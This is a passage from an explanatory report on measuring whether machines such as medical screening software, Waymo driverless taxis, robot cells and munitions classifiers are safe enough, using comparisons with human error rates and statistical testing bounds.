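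Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, who published the main trial in 2018, tested the software against thresholds set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, rather than against doctors doing the same job. They used specialist graders' readings of more detailed images as the reference. In 819 patients at ten primary-care sites, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been slightly below 85%.

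A fixed threshold saves each manufacturer the cost of testing a group of doctors, and the standard does not fall when one machine replaces another. Whether a sensitivity of 85% is good enough still depends on what care the patient would otherwise receive. It is a large improvement over no eye examination, but worse than a specialist with a sensitivity of 95%.

### From images to objects

Both systems sort images or patients and neither moves anything, but a recycling plant could still copy much of the Swedish design. It could randomly assign batches of waste to the machine or the hand sorters, so that both receive similar material, and then compare hand sorting with the whole arrangement, including the people who work alongside the machine. It would also need a later event that exposes misses, as interval cancers do in screening, such as a fire in the shredder.

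Medical screening often has a second chance to catch a missed case, which many plants lack. A woman whose cancer was missed may notice a lump or come back for the next round, and a diabetic patient should return in a year. A pressurised can that a sorting robot misses may reach the compactor within seconds. Hazardous waste missed in a sealed container may go undiscovered for decades, so a trial could not count the error.

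A trial of a sorting robot also has to count injuries to everyone nearby, as well as missed items.

### Driverless taxis and the average driver

Driverless taxis move among people, and they have covered enough miles that researchers can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues counted the crashes of Waymo's taxis over 127 million miles without a human driver, up to September 2025. They calculated human crash rates from 2023 crash and traffic data for the four counties in Arizona, California and Texas where the taxis drove most.

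Human drivers crash most often per mile between midnight and 4 a.m., and the taxis drive a larger share of their miles late at night and in crowded areas. The researchers calculated that people driving at the same times and places would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the local average, and compared the taxis with this adjusted rate.

| Crashes that involved | Waymo's rate compared with humans | 95% confidence interval |
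|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| An airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

All the researchers work for Waymo. Their paper is probably one of the two that Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) describes as peer-reviewed and accepted by the journal Traffic Injury Prevention. The adjustment favours the company, but the conclusion holds without it, since the reduction would still be roughly 69% to 75% instead of 82%.

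The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is separate from Waymo, reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, which has not yet passed peer review, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (a ratio of 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40).

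Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. The reduction in all crashes varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. Quartz (2026) reports that critics have called for more independent evaluation. The institute's study is only partly independent, because it relies on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports. Other companies do not publish enough mileage data for the same comparison.

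Waymo also publishes running totals, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026 and show 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Fatal crashes alone are still too rare for a direct comparison, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. At the human rate in the IIHS data, average drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. They would have roughly a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance, so Waymo's record of none is weak evidence about its fatal crash rate.

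### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard than the average human driving record, which includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", the standard by which British law already judges careless driving. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles.

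The Act does not specify how often careful and competent drivers crash, and measuring that rate could change how Waymo's taxis compare. If these drivers crash half as often as the average driver, the IIHS ratio of 0.32 becomes 0.64 and the taxis still do better. If they crash a quarter as often, the ratio becomes 1.28 and the taxis do worse.

Careful drivers also get into crashes that other people cause. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the likely main contributor in only 5 of its 64 crashes and a possible one in another 5. Comparing all crashes shows how much harm occurs around the taxis, but judging how carefully they drive requires looking at what each car did.

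In a factory, the equivalent benchmark is a trained, rested worker who follows the procedure, not the average across all workers and shifts. British employers may have to do better than that. If a cheap fence would reduce the risk further, the ALARP duty requires it even when the machine is already as safe as the most careful worker.

### Human errors that nobody recorded

A standard that compares a machine with people depends on an accurate human error rate. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes in the United States go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), while driverless-car companies have had to report even minor scrapes. In a recycling plant, a battery that a worker misses leaves no record if it doesn't catch fire.

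Unrecorded errors make people look safer than they are, which makes the standard harder for a machine to meet. Researchers can correct for these errors, but the result then depends on the correction. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which puts the human rate in its running totals at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its taxis. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and the taxis' rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower.

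Waymo's advantage is larger than this uncertainty. If a battery sorter performs within a percentage point of the workers, the same uncertainty could hide which is better, so its designers need to measure both in the same trial and by the same method, as the Swedish researchers did. The human rate may also differ between sites. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that German screening programmes, which also use double reading, found about 70% of cancers in 2011–2016. The rate in the Swedish control group was 73.8%.

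### The same total, different victims

Suppose sorting at a plant leads to two serious injuries a year, both before and after the plant installs a robot. Before, both victims were hand sorters who cut themselves on sharp waste. Afterwards, one is a technician hit by the robot's arm, and the other is a disposal-site worker injured when a can the robot missed bursts. The total is unchanged, but the risk has moved from the sorters to the technician and the disposal worker, who may gain nothing from the robot.

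Sorting lines that use the same classifier can also all make the same error at once, whereas hand sorters differ in what they miss. A new type of battery that the classifier cannot recognise could get past a hundred lines on the same day, even if their average error rate was low the year before.

Waymo's taxis improve on human drivers more for some types of crash than for others. In the company's running totals, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% less frequent than for human drivers, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% less frequent. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, but almost half of Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares such shares across companies. This method doesn't need mileage data, but it cannot show whether any type of crash has become more frequent.

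The IIHS researchers counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, and 2 in which the Waymo car hit the one ahead. Waymo cars were hit from behind at a rate 40% below the human figure, although the confidence interval just includes no improvement. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this estimate is based on only three crashes and its confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later totals show 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65, so the higher early rate was probably noise.

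Crash rates omit some harms. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions driverless taxis that pass school buses, block emergency vehicles or park in bike lanes. It also objects to using human drivers as the benchmark, because public transport is much safer and would set a higher standard.

Supporters of comparison can set a separate margin for each group of people and each kind of hazard. In MASAI's subgroup analysis, sensitivity rose in every age group, and from 60% to 71.1% in women with extremely dense breasts, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The analysis found no such improvement for in-situ cancers, which have not yet invaded surrounding tissue.

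Separate margins require a much larger trial. If the 5,000 batteries in each group of the recycling trial were made up of ten types, with 500 of each, the interval for a single type would be about 2.7 points either side, too wide to meet a 1-point margin. The plant would have to concentrate on the types most likely to start a fire. Supporters can also argue that rejecting a machine that halves total injuries also means choosing who gets hurt, since the people it would have saved are injured instead.

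### When people make almost no recorded errors

Comparison with human performance can also be the strictest standard. British nuclear sites report zero misconsignment with manual sorting. A margin like the Swedish one would allow a sorting machine no recorded errors there, because 20 per cent more than zero is still zero.

The plant could instead use an absolute margin, such as one misconsigned item in 100,000. Someone would then have to justify that number from the harm such an item could do, which the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

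A record of zero also needs checking before it becomes the standard, because if nobody opens the containers after they leave the site, they may hold unnoticed errors. The record also covers the whole manual process, while the proposed classifier, with its 80% detection rate, would replace only the visual step. Workers probably miss some items at that step too, but the regulator gives no figure for them, so nobody can yet tell whether the machine is worse at it. A second team could measure the workers' detection rate by re-sorting a sample of the waste.

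At sites such as Oldbury, no sorting machine can miss fewer hazards than the present policy of treating all mixed waste as hazardous. Supporters of the machine have to show that the money saved justifies the extra risk, and a non-inferiority test that measures only misses cannot show this.

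## Can testing show that misses are rare enough?

A record of zero errors means little without the number of items handled. If nuclear sites had recorded no misconsignments over 300 hazardous items, their true error rate could still be almost 1 in 100. The same record over 30,000 items would be hard to reconcile with a rate above 1 in 10,000. The number of test items likewise limits how low an error rate a manufacturer can demonstrate for a sorting machine.

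### The zero-failure bound

Testers send *n* hazardous items past a machine, and it misses none. If its true miss rate is *p*, it catches any one item with probability 1 − *p*, and it catches all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. By convention, testers rule out every miss rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is

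*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Miss rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3.5 days |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | about 60 million | 19 years |

The last row gives the highest miss rate that would be acceptable for the unfenced robot cell. To show by testing that misses are this rare, someone would have to walk into the cell every ten seconds, day and night, for 19 years.

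The first row is the "90/95" rule of non-destructive testing, the inspection of parts without damaging them. It is also the target for the weld radiographs in ONR's sandbox. A system that finds 29 defects out of 29 has shown at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. A test that allows one miss needs 46 defects, and one that allows two needs 61. Testers must choose the number of defects in advance, because if they keep adding more until the result is good enough, a poor system has more than a 5% chance of passing.

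Machines that meet the requirement often fail a zero-miss test. One that misses 5% of defects, half the permitted rate, has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 test defects, and one that misses 1% still fails a quarter of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a manufacturer therefore needs either a machine far better than the requirement or a larger test that allows a few misses.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean result. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that this particular system is good enough. If twenty manufacturers each submit a detector that misses slightly more than 10% of defects, about one will pass despite being too poor.

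Only hazardous items can be missed, so only they count as trials when estimating the miss rate. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two misses and two false alarms. That is one miss in 25,000 decisions, but if only 500 of the decisions involved real danger, the monitor missed one danger in 250. They also show that a log that records errors without separating misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

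### Why the highest targets are out of reach

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic case against proving very high reliability by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Observing one failure would take an average of about 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

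They also considered whether programmers could test and repair a program, then extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. Even if that trend had continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a test with no failures. If a system has run for *t* hours without failing, that person should put the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing at *t*/(*t* + *s*). A detector that has missed nobody for a year therefore has only a 50% chance of missing nobody in the next year.

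Testing also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures by a factor of only 3.7. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours before the repair are weak evidence about the repaired software. The problem is worse when a classifier is retrained, because retraining can change its response to any image, so strictly the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero.

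Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

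Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, so 275 million miles is no longer an unrealistic distance. However, the taxis drove most of those miles in service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could prove before release. The 275 million miles must also be free of deaths and driven without changes to the vehicle, but companies normally update their cars as the miles accumulate.

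Butler and Finelli explain that testing redundant parts separately and multiplying their failure rates doesn't avoid this problem for software, because the failures may not be independent. If three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. If the true joint rate is 10⁻⁵ an hour, a year of testing will probably reveal no joint failure, and a team that assumes independence will overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

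The six-channel obstacle detector for freight trains has the same difficulty. Proving directly that its channels fail together on fewer than 1 in 830,000 obstacles would require testing it on about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss. At two obstacles a day, that would take 3,400 years.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4. The standard also acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

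Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input but that testers can run quickly. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 16 days. The robot cell also receives inputs rarely, at one entry an hour. At ten entries a second, testers could run 60 million in about 69 days. People can't enter a cell that fast, so testers would have to use recorded or simulated images of entries.

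### Counting what engineers already know

Strigini still defends the arithmetic. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes a message in which he says Kalra and Paddock's conclusion is right if miles without an accident are the only evidence. But engineers usually have other evidence, such as the design, verification results and the record of similar products.

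Conservative Bayesian inference combines such evidence with test results. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible miss rate before testing starts. Few assessors can justify one, and if the test shows no misses, the details they invent can determine the result. Zhao and his co-authors require only that the assessor state a confidence *θ* that the miss rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*, which is stricter than the required rate *p*, and a floor below which no real system's miss rate could fall.

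Many distributions fit those statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. After *n* clean trials, this worst case puts probability *θ* exactly on *ε* and the rest just above *p*. Bayes' theorem then gives a final confidence of

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

For the robot cell, *p* is 5 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose the engineers aimed ten times lower, at 5 × 10⁻⁹.

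| Confidence before testing that the detector meets the goal | Clean trials for 95% confidence in 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Time at one every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 million | 21 years |
| 80% | 35 million | 11 years |
| 90% | 17 million | 5 years |
| 94% | 4 million | 16 months |
| 95% | none | none |

The reduction in testing comes almost entirely from the prior confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make road testing feasible if confidence in the vehicle is already relatively high. An assessor who starts at 95% confidence needs no test, so the conclusion depends on whether that starting figure is justified.

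It is hard to see how prior confidence in a learned detector could be justified. One source of such confidence is the past success of the method used to develop it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* projects, someone with no earlier opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successes would justify 90% confidence. But a success here is a detector that misses fewer than 1 person in 200 million, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take 600 million trials without a miss for each of the eight detectors.

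The method is more promising where prior confidence comes from something simpler than the classifier. Zhao and colleagues suggest a safety subsystem that stops a vehicle and might not use machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional means. The same argument could apply to a robot cell with a good light curtain, but most of the confidence would then come from the light curtain rather than the classifier.

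A single miss can also greatly increase the number of trials needed. With 90% prior confidence and an invented floor of one miss in a trillion, one miss raises the requirement from 17 million trials to about 230 million. The classical method, which ignores prior evidence, would need about 95 million. The requirement rises so much because, after a miss, the worst-case prior is one in which a detector that met its goal would be almost perfect, and such a detector would hardly ever have missed anyone.

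The final confidence is a true lower limit only if the assessor's starting statements are sound, the trials are independent and the miss rate stays constant.

### Weighting each kind of case

Ordinary test-set accuracy is based on the assumption that each kind of image is as common in the test set as in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues say in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (2021) that this is rarely true. Like Pai, they add up the probabilities of the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The total depends on the operational profile, which describes how often each possible input occurs.

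To apply this idea, a tester can divide the hazards into types, measure the miss rate for each, and multiply each rate by that type's share of the hazards met in use. These figures for two robot cells that use the same detector are invented.

| How the person enters | Miss rate | Share of entries, plant A | Share of entries, plant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.01% | 94% | 90% |
| Behind a box | 0.2% | 5% | 5% |
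| Kneeling | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **0.07%** | **0.27%** |

The second plant can reuse the first plant's test results and change only the weights. Testers can also include kneeling people in far more trials than their natural share, which shows where the detector is weak without distorting the overall figure.

However, weighting does not reduce the number of miss-free trials needed to support a given limit on the overall miss rate. With 3,000 trials and no misses, that limit is 0.1% if each type's share of the trials matches its share in use, and higher otherwise.

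To get more from each test image, the researchers also check whether the classifier's answer stays the same after they change the image slightly. They rely on an earlier finding that, in the image collections examined, pictures of different classes differ by several times more than the small changes used in such checks. A slightly altered picture of a person therefore still shows a person and can keep its label. The extra evidence covers only near-copies of the test images, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would recognize a man kneeling in a new position. The researchers' main demonstration used a simulated underwater vehicle.

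If the weights are right and the types cover every case, the weighted figure is a sound estimate of the miss rate in use. For the robot cell, the second condition is almost impossible to check. A forgotten type that accounts for one in a million entries, and that the detector always misses, adds 10⁻⁶ to the miss rate, which alone is 20 times the target.

### A promise that holds on average

Conformal prediction sets the operating point from a small number of hazardous examples. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues use it to keep the miss rate of a warning system below a chosen level *ε* with about 1/*ε* examples. They tested it on a driver alert system and a robot that grasps objects, and in many set-ups fewer than 1% of safe cases triggered a false alarm.

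A sorting plant could use the simplest version with 19 hazardous items. Testers record each item's score and set the threshold at the lowest. If nothing distinguishes the next hazardous item from these, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The machine misses the item only if it scores below all the others, which has a 1 in 20 chance of happening. With *T* examples, the chance of a miss is 1/(*T* + 1).

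This works however bad the classifier is, because the threshold drops when a bad classifier gives some hazards very low scores. The lower threshold causes more false alarms.

The zero-failure bound needs 59 trials without a miss to rule out a miss rate above 5%, while the conformal method needs 19 examples to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%. The conformal method needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker, since its 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 items that the testers might have drawn, as well as over the next item.

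If 100 plants followed the procedure, each with its own 19 items, their average miss rate would be 5%, but about 38 of them would have a machine that misses more than 5%, and about 14 would have one that misses more than 10%. The rates vary because some plants' items include a hazard that is very hard to recognise, which leads to a cautious threshold, while others include only easy ones, which leads to a threshold that is too high. The probability that a plant's miss rate exceeds *p* is (1 − *p*)ᵀ, the same expression as in the zero-failure bound. A plant would therefore need 59 examples to have at most a 5% chance of a miss rate above 5%.

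Luo and colleagues argue that a guarantee that holds on average suits a single driver, who will probably face at most one collision, better than a company with a large fleet, whose failures may be correlated. A sorting plant is more like the fleet, because if it happens to get a poor threshold, it uses that threshold on every item until someone changes it.

This also reduces the number of examples needed by only about a factor of three. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ would take 20 million hazardous examples, or more than six years at one every ten seconds. Luo and his co-authors show that no method can do much better, because a system that used only *T* examples to guarantee a miss rate much lower than one in *T* would have to raise an alarm almost every time.

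The promise depends on exchangeability, which means that the examples and the new item were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is a weaker assumption than independence, but it fails if the new item is a kind of battery that did not exist when the testers chose their examples. The average miss rate can also hide a type of hazard that the machine nearly always misses. A plant can set a separate threshold for each type if it can tell the types apart beforehand, but it then needs about 1/*ε* examples of each type.

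### Sixty frames of one man

A camera that takes ten images a second records 60 images of a person who spends six seconds crossing the robot cell. If 500 people cross and the detector finds them in all 30,000 images, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.6% of entries, or 1 in 167. The limit is based on the 500 entries, not the 30,000 images, because the safety requirement concerns people. The table's figure of 1 in 10,000 therefore does not apply.

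Like the twelve images of the taxiway sign, the 60 images of one man are not separate trials. A standard formula for clustered samples gives a rough idea of how much information they contain. If *N* images come in groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between errors within a group, they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent images. With *r* = 0.9, the 30,000 images are worth about 550. Even with *r* = 0.5, they are worth fewer than 1,000.

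Salako and Muhammad give an illustrative log of such data, in which a car's distance from another object shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres over six successive decisions. The log contains two correct interventions, a false alarm and a miss, but all six decisions come from a single approach. They accept that independence is "only approximate, at best" for such decisions.

Reusing the same objects causes the same problem. A tester who sends 30 cans down the belt 1,000 times each learns a lot about those cans and how they tumble, but little about a can of another shape. Running the 30,000 trials needed to test for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would take only three and a half days on the belt, but collecting thousands of different hazardous items could take far longer.

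Some statistical methods allow for doubt about whether tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be correlated and finds, counterintuitively, that seeing some failures can allow confidence in a system to approach certainty. A likely reason is that an unbroken run of successes could mean either that the system is good or that the tests were all effectively the same. A few scattered failures make the second explanation less plausible.

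### When simulated items count

Simulation can supply millions of examples of hazards that nobody wants to create in real life, such as people stumbling in front of a moving arm. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. But the National Academies committee warns that a classifier's performance can change when it moves from simulated to real data.

Let *q* be the share of real entries on which the detector would behave differently than on the simulated version. The real miss rate can then be as high as the simulated rate plus *q*. If 60 million simulated entries produce no misses, the simulated rate is at most 5 × 10⁻⁸. But if *q* is 1 in 10,000, the bound on the real rate is about 10⁻⁴, and it would still be about 10⁻⁴ after another billion simulated entries.

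Testers can estimate *q* by filming real entries, simulating each one and comparing the detector's outputs. If the outputs agree in all 299 pairs, the testers can rule out a *q* above 1%. But if the detector also found the person in all 299 real entries, the testers could have ruled out a miss rate above 1% from those entries alone. On this evidence, the millions of simulated entries have not lowered that limit.

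A simulator can still support a stronger claim if its errors are on the safe side, for example because simulated people are always harder to see than real ones, but this needs separate proof. Simulation is more useful for finding misses than for showing that there are none, because testers can recreate a simulated failure with a real person at a safe distance.

Recorded events are not always a substitute for testing. When a safety monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened without the braking, so analysts have to reconstruct it. Salako and Muhammad note that such reconstructions depend on the model used and may be inconclusive.

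A simulator also cannot include a hazard that its designers have not thought of. The National Academies committee makes a similar point about novelty detectors, which are meant to warn when an item is unlike anything in the training data. Developers test these detectors on types of item withheld from training, but nobody can check before deployment whether those types resemble the unfamiliar items that the system will encounter.

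### Asking less of the classifier

Littlewood and Strigini preferred designing plants that do not need such reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidance of the time, under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. At about that failure rate, the testing time in the table also goes from days to months.

If the robot cell's detector is credited with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the rest of the design has to reduce the risk by a further factor of 2,000. A second barrier that fails on no more than 1 entry in 2,000 would be enough, and testers could show that with about 6,000 trials without a failure. This again assumes that the barriers fail independently. No feasible test can establish independence at this level, so the argument for it has to be based on how the barriers work. That argument is much stronger for a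 light curtain than for a second camera.

Measured miss rates remain useful below these limits. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that doing so helps to show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Standards are unlikely to require quantification because it probably isn't possible in every case, so a company that only follows the standard may overlook a chance to reduce risk.

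## Does a trial predict performance in live use?

A test measures how often a machine misses the items that testers gave it, but the plant that buys the machine will use it for years on other items and in other conditions. An American programme studied how well results carry over from one site to another, using a buried hazard that can kill people who dig in the wrong spot.

Old firing ranges contain unexploded shells, mortar rounds and rockets, mixed with far more scrap metal. ITRC's *Geophysical Classification for Munitions Response* (2014), a fact sheet for state regulators, estimated that more than 4,900 American sites needed work and that it would be completed in 2100. An ordinary metal detector cannot distinguish a shell from a horseshoe, so crews traditionally dig up the source of every signal as if it could explode. Often more than 99% of what they dig up is not a munition, according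 to the Defense Department research programmes SERDP-ESTCP. From 2007 to 2015, these programmes ran 26 demonstrations of methods that sort the signals before anyone digs. Such methods can make two kinds of error, leaving a munition in the ground (a miss) or sending crews to dig up scrap (a false alarm).

In the demonstrations, crews dug up everything, including the items the software had classified as scrap, so the organisers could count every miss. In a live clean-up, crews save money by not digging up the items classified as scrap, so nobody finds out what those items were.

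### Measuring a buried object

The sensor sends a pulse of current through a coil, which magnetises the buried object. When the pulse stops, electric currents circulate in the metal and fade within milliseconds, and other coils record the signal as they do. The signal's strength depends partly on the size of the object, and its decay on the thickness and material of the object's walls.

Software then fits a physical model to the recording, adjusting the object's depth, its angle and its response along three perpendicular axes until the predicted signal matches the measured one. Geophysicists call this inversion. A long, round shell has one large response along its length and two smaller, similar ones across it, whereas a jagged fragment usually has three different ones.

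Inversion removes the effects of depth and angle. *Implementing Advanced Classification on Munitions Response Sites* (Andrews and Nelson, 2011), the programme's guide for project managers, shows three small projectiles whose raw signals differ widely but whose fitted responses are almost the same. A classifier then estimates how closely the object resembles a munition. Some classifiers search a library of known munitions for a match, and others learn or apply a boundary between munitions and scrap, based on properties such as size and decay.

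The fitted responses describe the object itself, so measurements of a mortar round in Alabama can help identify one in California. A munition of an unfamiliar type may still look suspicious because it is long, symmetrical and thick-walled. A camera-based classifier has no equivalent to this fitting step, because its pixels change with the lighting, the camera angle and dirt on the lens. Results from these trials should therefore carry over to new sites better than results for a camera above a conveyor belt.

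### From survey to stopping point

Andrews and Nelson describe the work in roughly this order:

1. A quality-control team buries inert munitions, or pieces of steel pipe of similar size, at recorded positions. The people who survey, analyse and dig do not know where they are. This is blind seeding, and the team buries enough seeds for the crew to pass about one a day.
2. The crew surveys the whole site and lists every signal above a threshold. The threshold is the weakest signal that a munition of interest should give at its expected depth and least favourable angle. At one site this was 11 millivolts, for a 60-millimetre mortar round 45 centimetres down.
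3. The crew returns with a more advanced sensor and holds it still over each listed signal. Analysts run the inversion on the new data.
4. The classifier ranks the signals from most to least likely to be a munition. Signals that analysts cannot interpret go straight onto the dig list.
5. The analysts choose a stopping point, which is the system's operating point. The crew will dig everything ranked above it and leave everything below it.
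6. The crew digs, and a geophysicist checks that each recovered object fits the prediction for that hole.
7. The quality-control team checks whether all the seeds ranked above the stopping point. The analysts use the answer and the contents of the holes to adjust the classifier or move the stopping point, and the crew digs more if necessary.

The contents of the holes help show whether the stopping point is low enough on the list. These results come from one analysis at Camp Butner, a former army camp in North Carolina.

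| Holes dug so far | Munitions found so far, including seeds | Share of holes since the previous row that held a munition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 150 | 144 | 88% |
| 200 | 153 | 18% |
| 250 | 161 | 16% |
| 328 | 163 | 3% |

Andrews and Nelson consider this stopping point cautious because the last hundred or so holes contained only scrap. But the table lists two munitions in the last 78 holes, so a more cautious site manager might have kept digging.

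In another analysis of the same site, the contractor missed four seeds. The site team told the contractor that it had missed some seeds, but not which ones. The contractor's second attempt still missed two. The team could then ask for a different analysis, collect more data or dig up everything.

This feedback improves the classifier but weakens the test. If analysts keep adjusting the stopping point until they have caught every seed, the seeds have become training data, and a perfect score on them proves much less. Not telling the analysts which seeds they missed slows this down. Seeds that were not used in the adjustments would be a better check.

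### Results by site and sensor

The programme chose an easy site first, then two progressively harder ones. The older sensor in this table is the EM61, the usual commercial instrument. The percentages are shares of the scrap that crews could have left in the ground.

| Site | Munitions | Older sensor | Advanced sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp Sibert, Alabama | One large type of mortar round | About 50% | Nearly perfect sorting |
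| San Luis Obispo, California | Several types, mostly medium and large | About 50% | About 75% or more |
| Camp Butner, North Carolina | Several types, including 37-millimetre projectiles the size of the scrap | Nothing useful | Over 90% for the best analyses |

Andrews and Nelson report that analysts using the advanced sensors took 75% to more than 90% of the scrap off the dig list while keeping every munition on it. Analysts did this routinely at the first two sites, but only some managed it at Camp Butner. Andrews and Nelson also report that the older sensor kept all the detected munitions on the list at the first two sites. However, SERDP-ESTCP says that nearly all of the munitions were kept at San Luis Obispo, and the few missed would matter more than the unnecessary digging avoided.

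*The UXO Classification Demonstration at Former Camp Butner, NC* (Cazares, Tuley and Ayers, 2011) gives the fullest account of the Butner trial. The organisers buried 160 test items, called seeds, because real munitions were too rare to give useful statistics. Six teams analysed the signals, and two companies analysed them further after the organisers released the answers. The evaluators scored 54 ranked lists. Advanced physical models classified every munition correctly while avoiding 92% of the unnecessary digs with one advanced sensor, the MetalMapper, and 95% with another, TEMTADS.

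Those two figures are among the best from the 54 lists. A live clean-up team has to choose its analyst, software and stopping point before anyone knows the answers, so it should expect worse results. However, commercial companies with little experience of this work did better than the specialists who had trained them, which suggests that other people can learn the method.

The trial's classification scores also leave out munitions that the initial survey failed to detect. When the crew used the MetalMapper for that survey, it missed two small projectiles buried 30 centimetres down. The older sensor detected all 160 seeds, although it was much worse at classifying them. Even if a classifier catches every detected munition, undetected ones may remain in the ground. By the zero-failure bound, even a perfect score on 160 seeds is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 2%.

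In its closing summary, SERDP-ESTCP states that on most sites the method can identify all the munitions and rule out 70% to 95% of the scrap. ITRC gives a lower range of 50% to 70% for some demonstrations and explains that crowded sites with many types of munition required more digging to find every munition. At Camp Beale in California, good classification would have reduced the scrap items dug up from 1,310 to 285.

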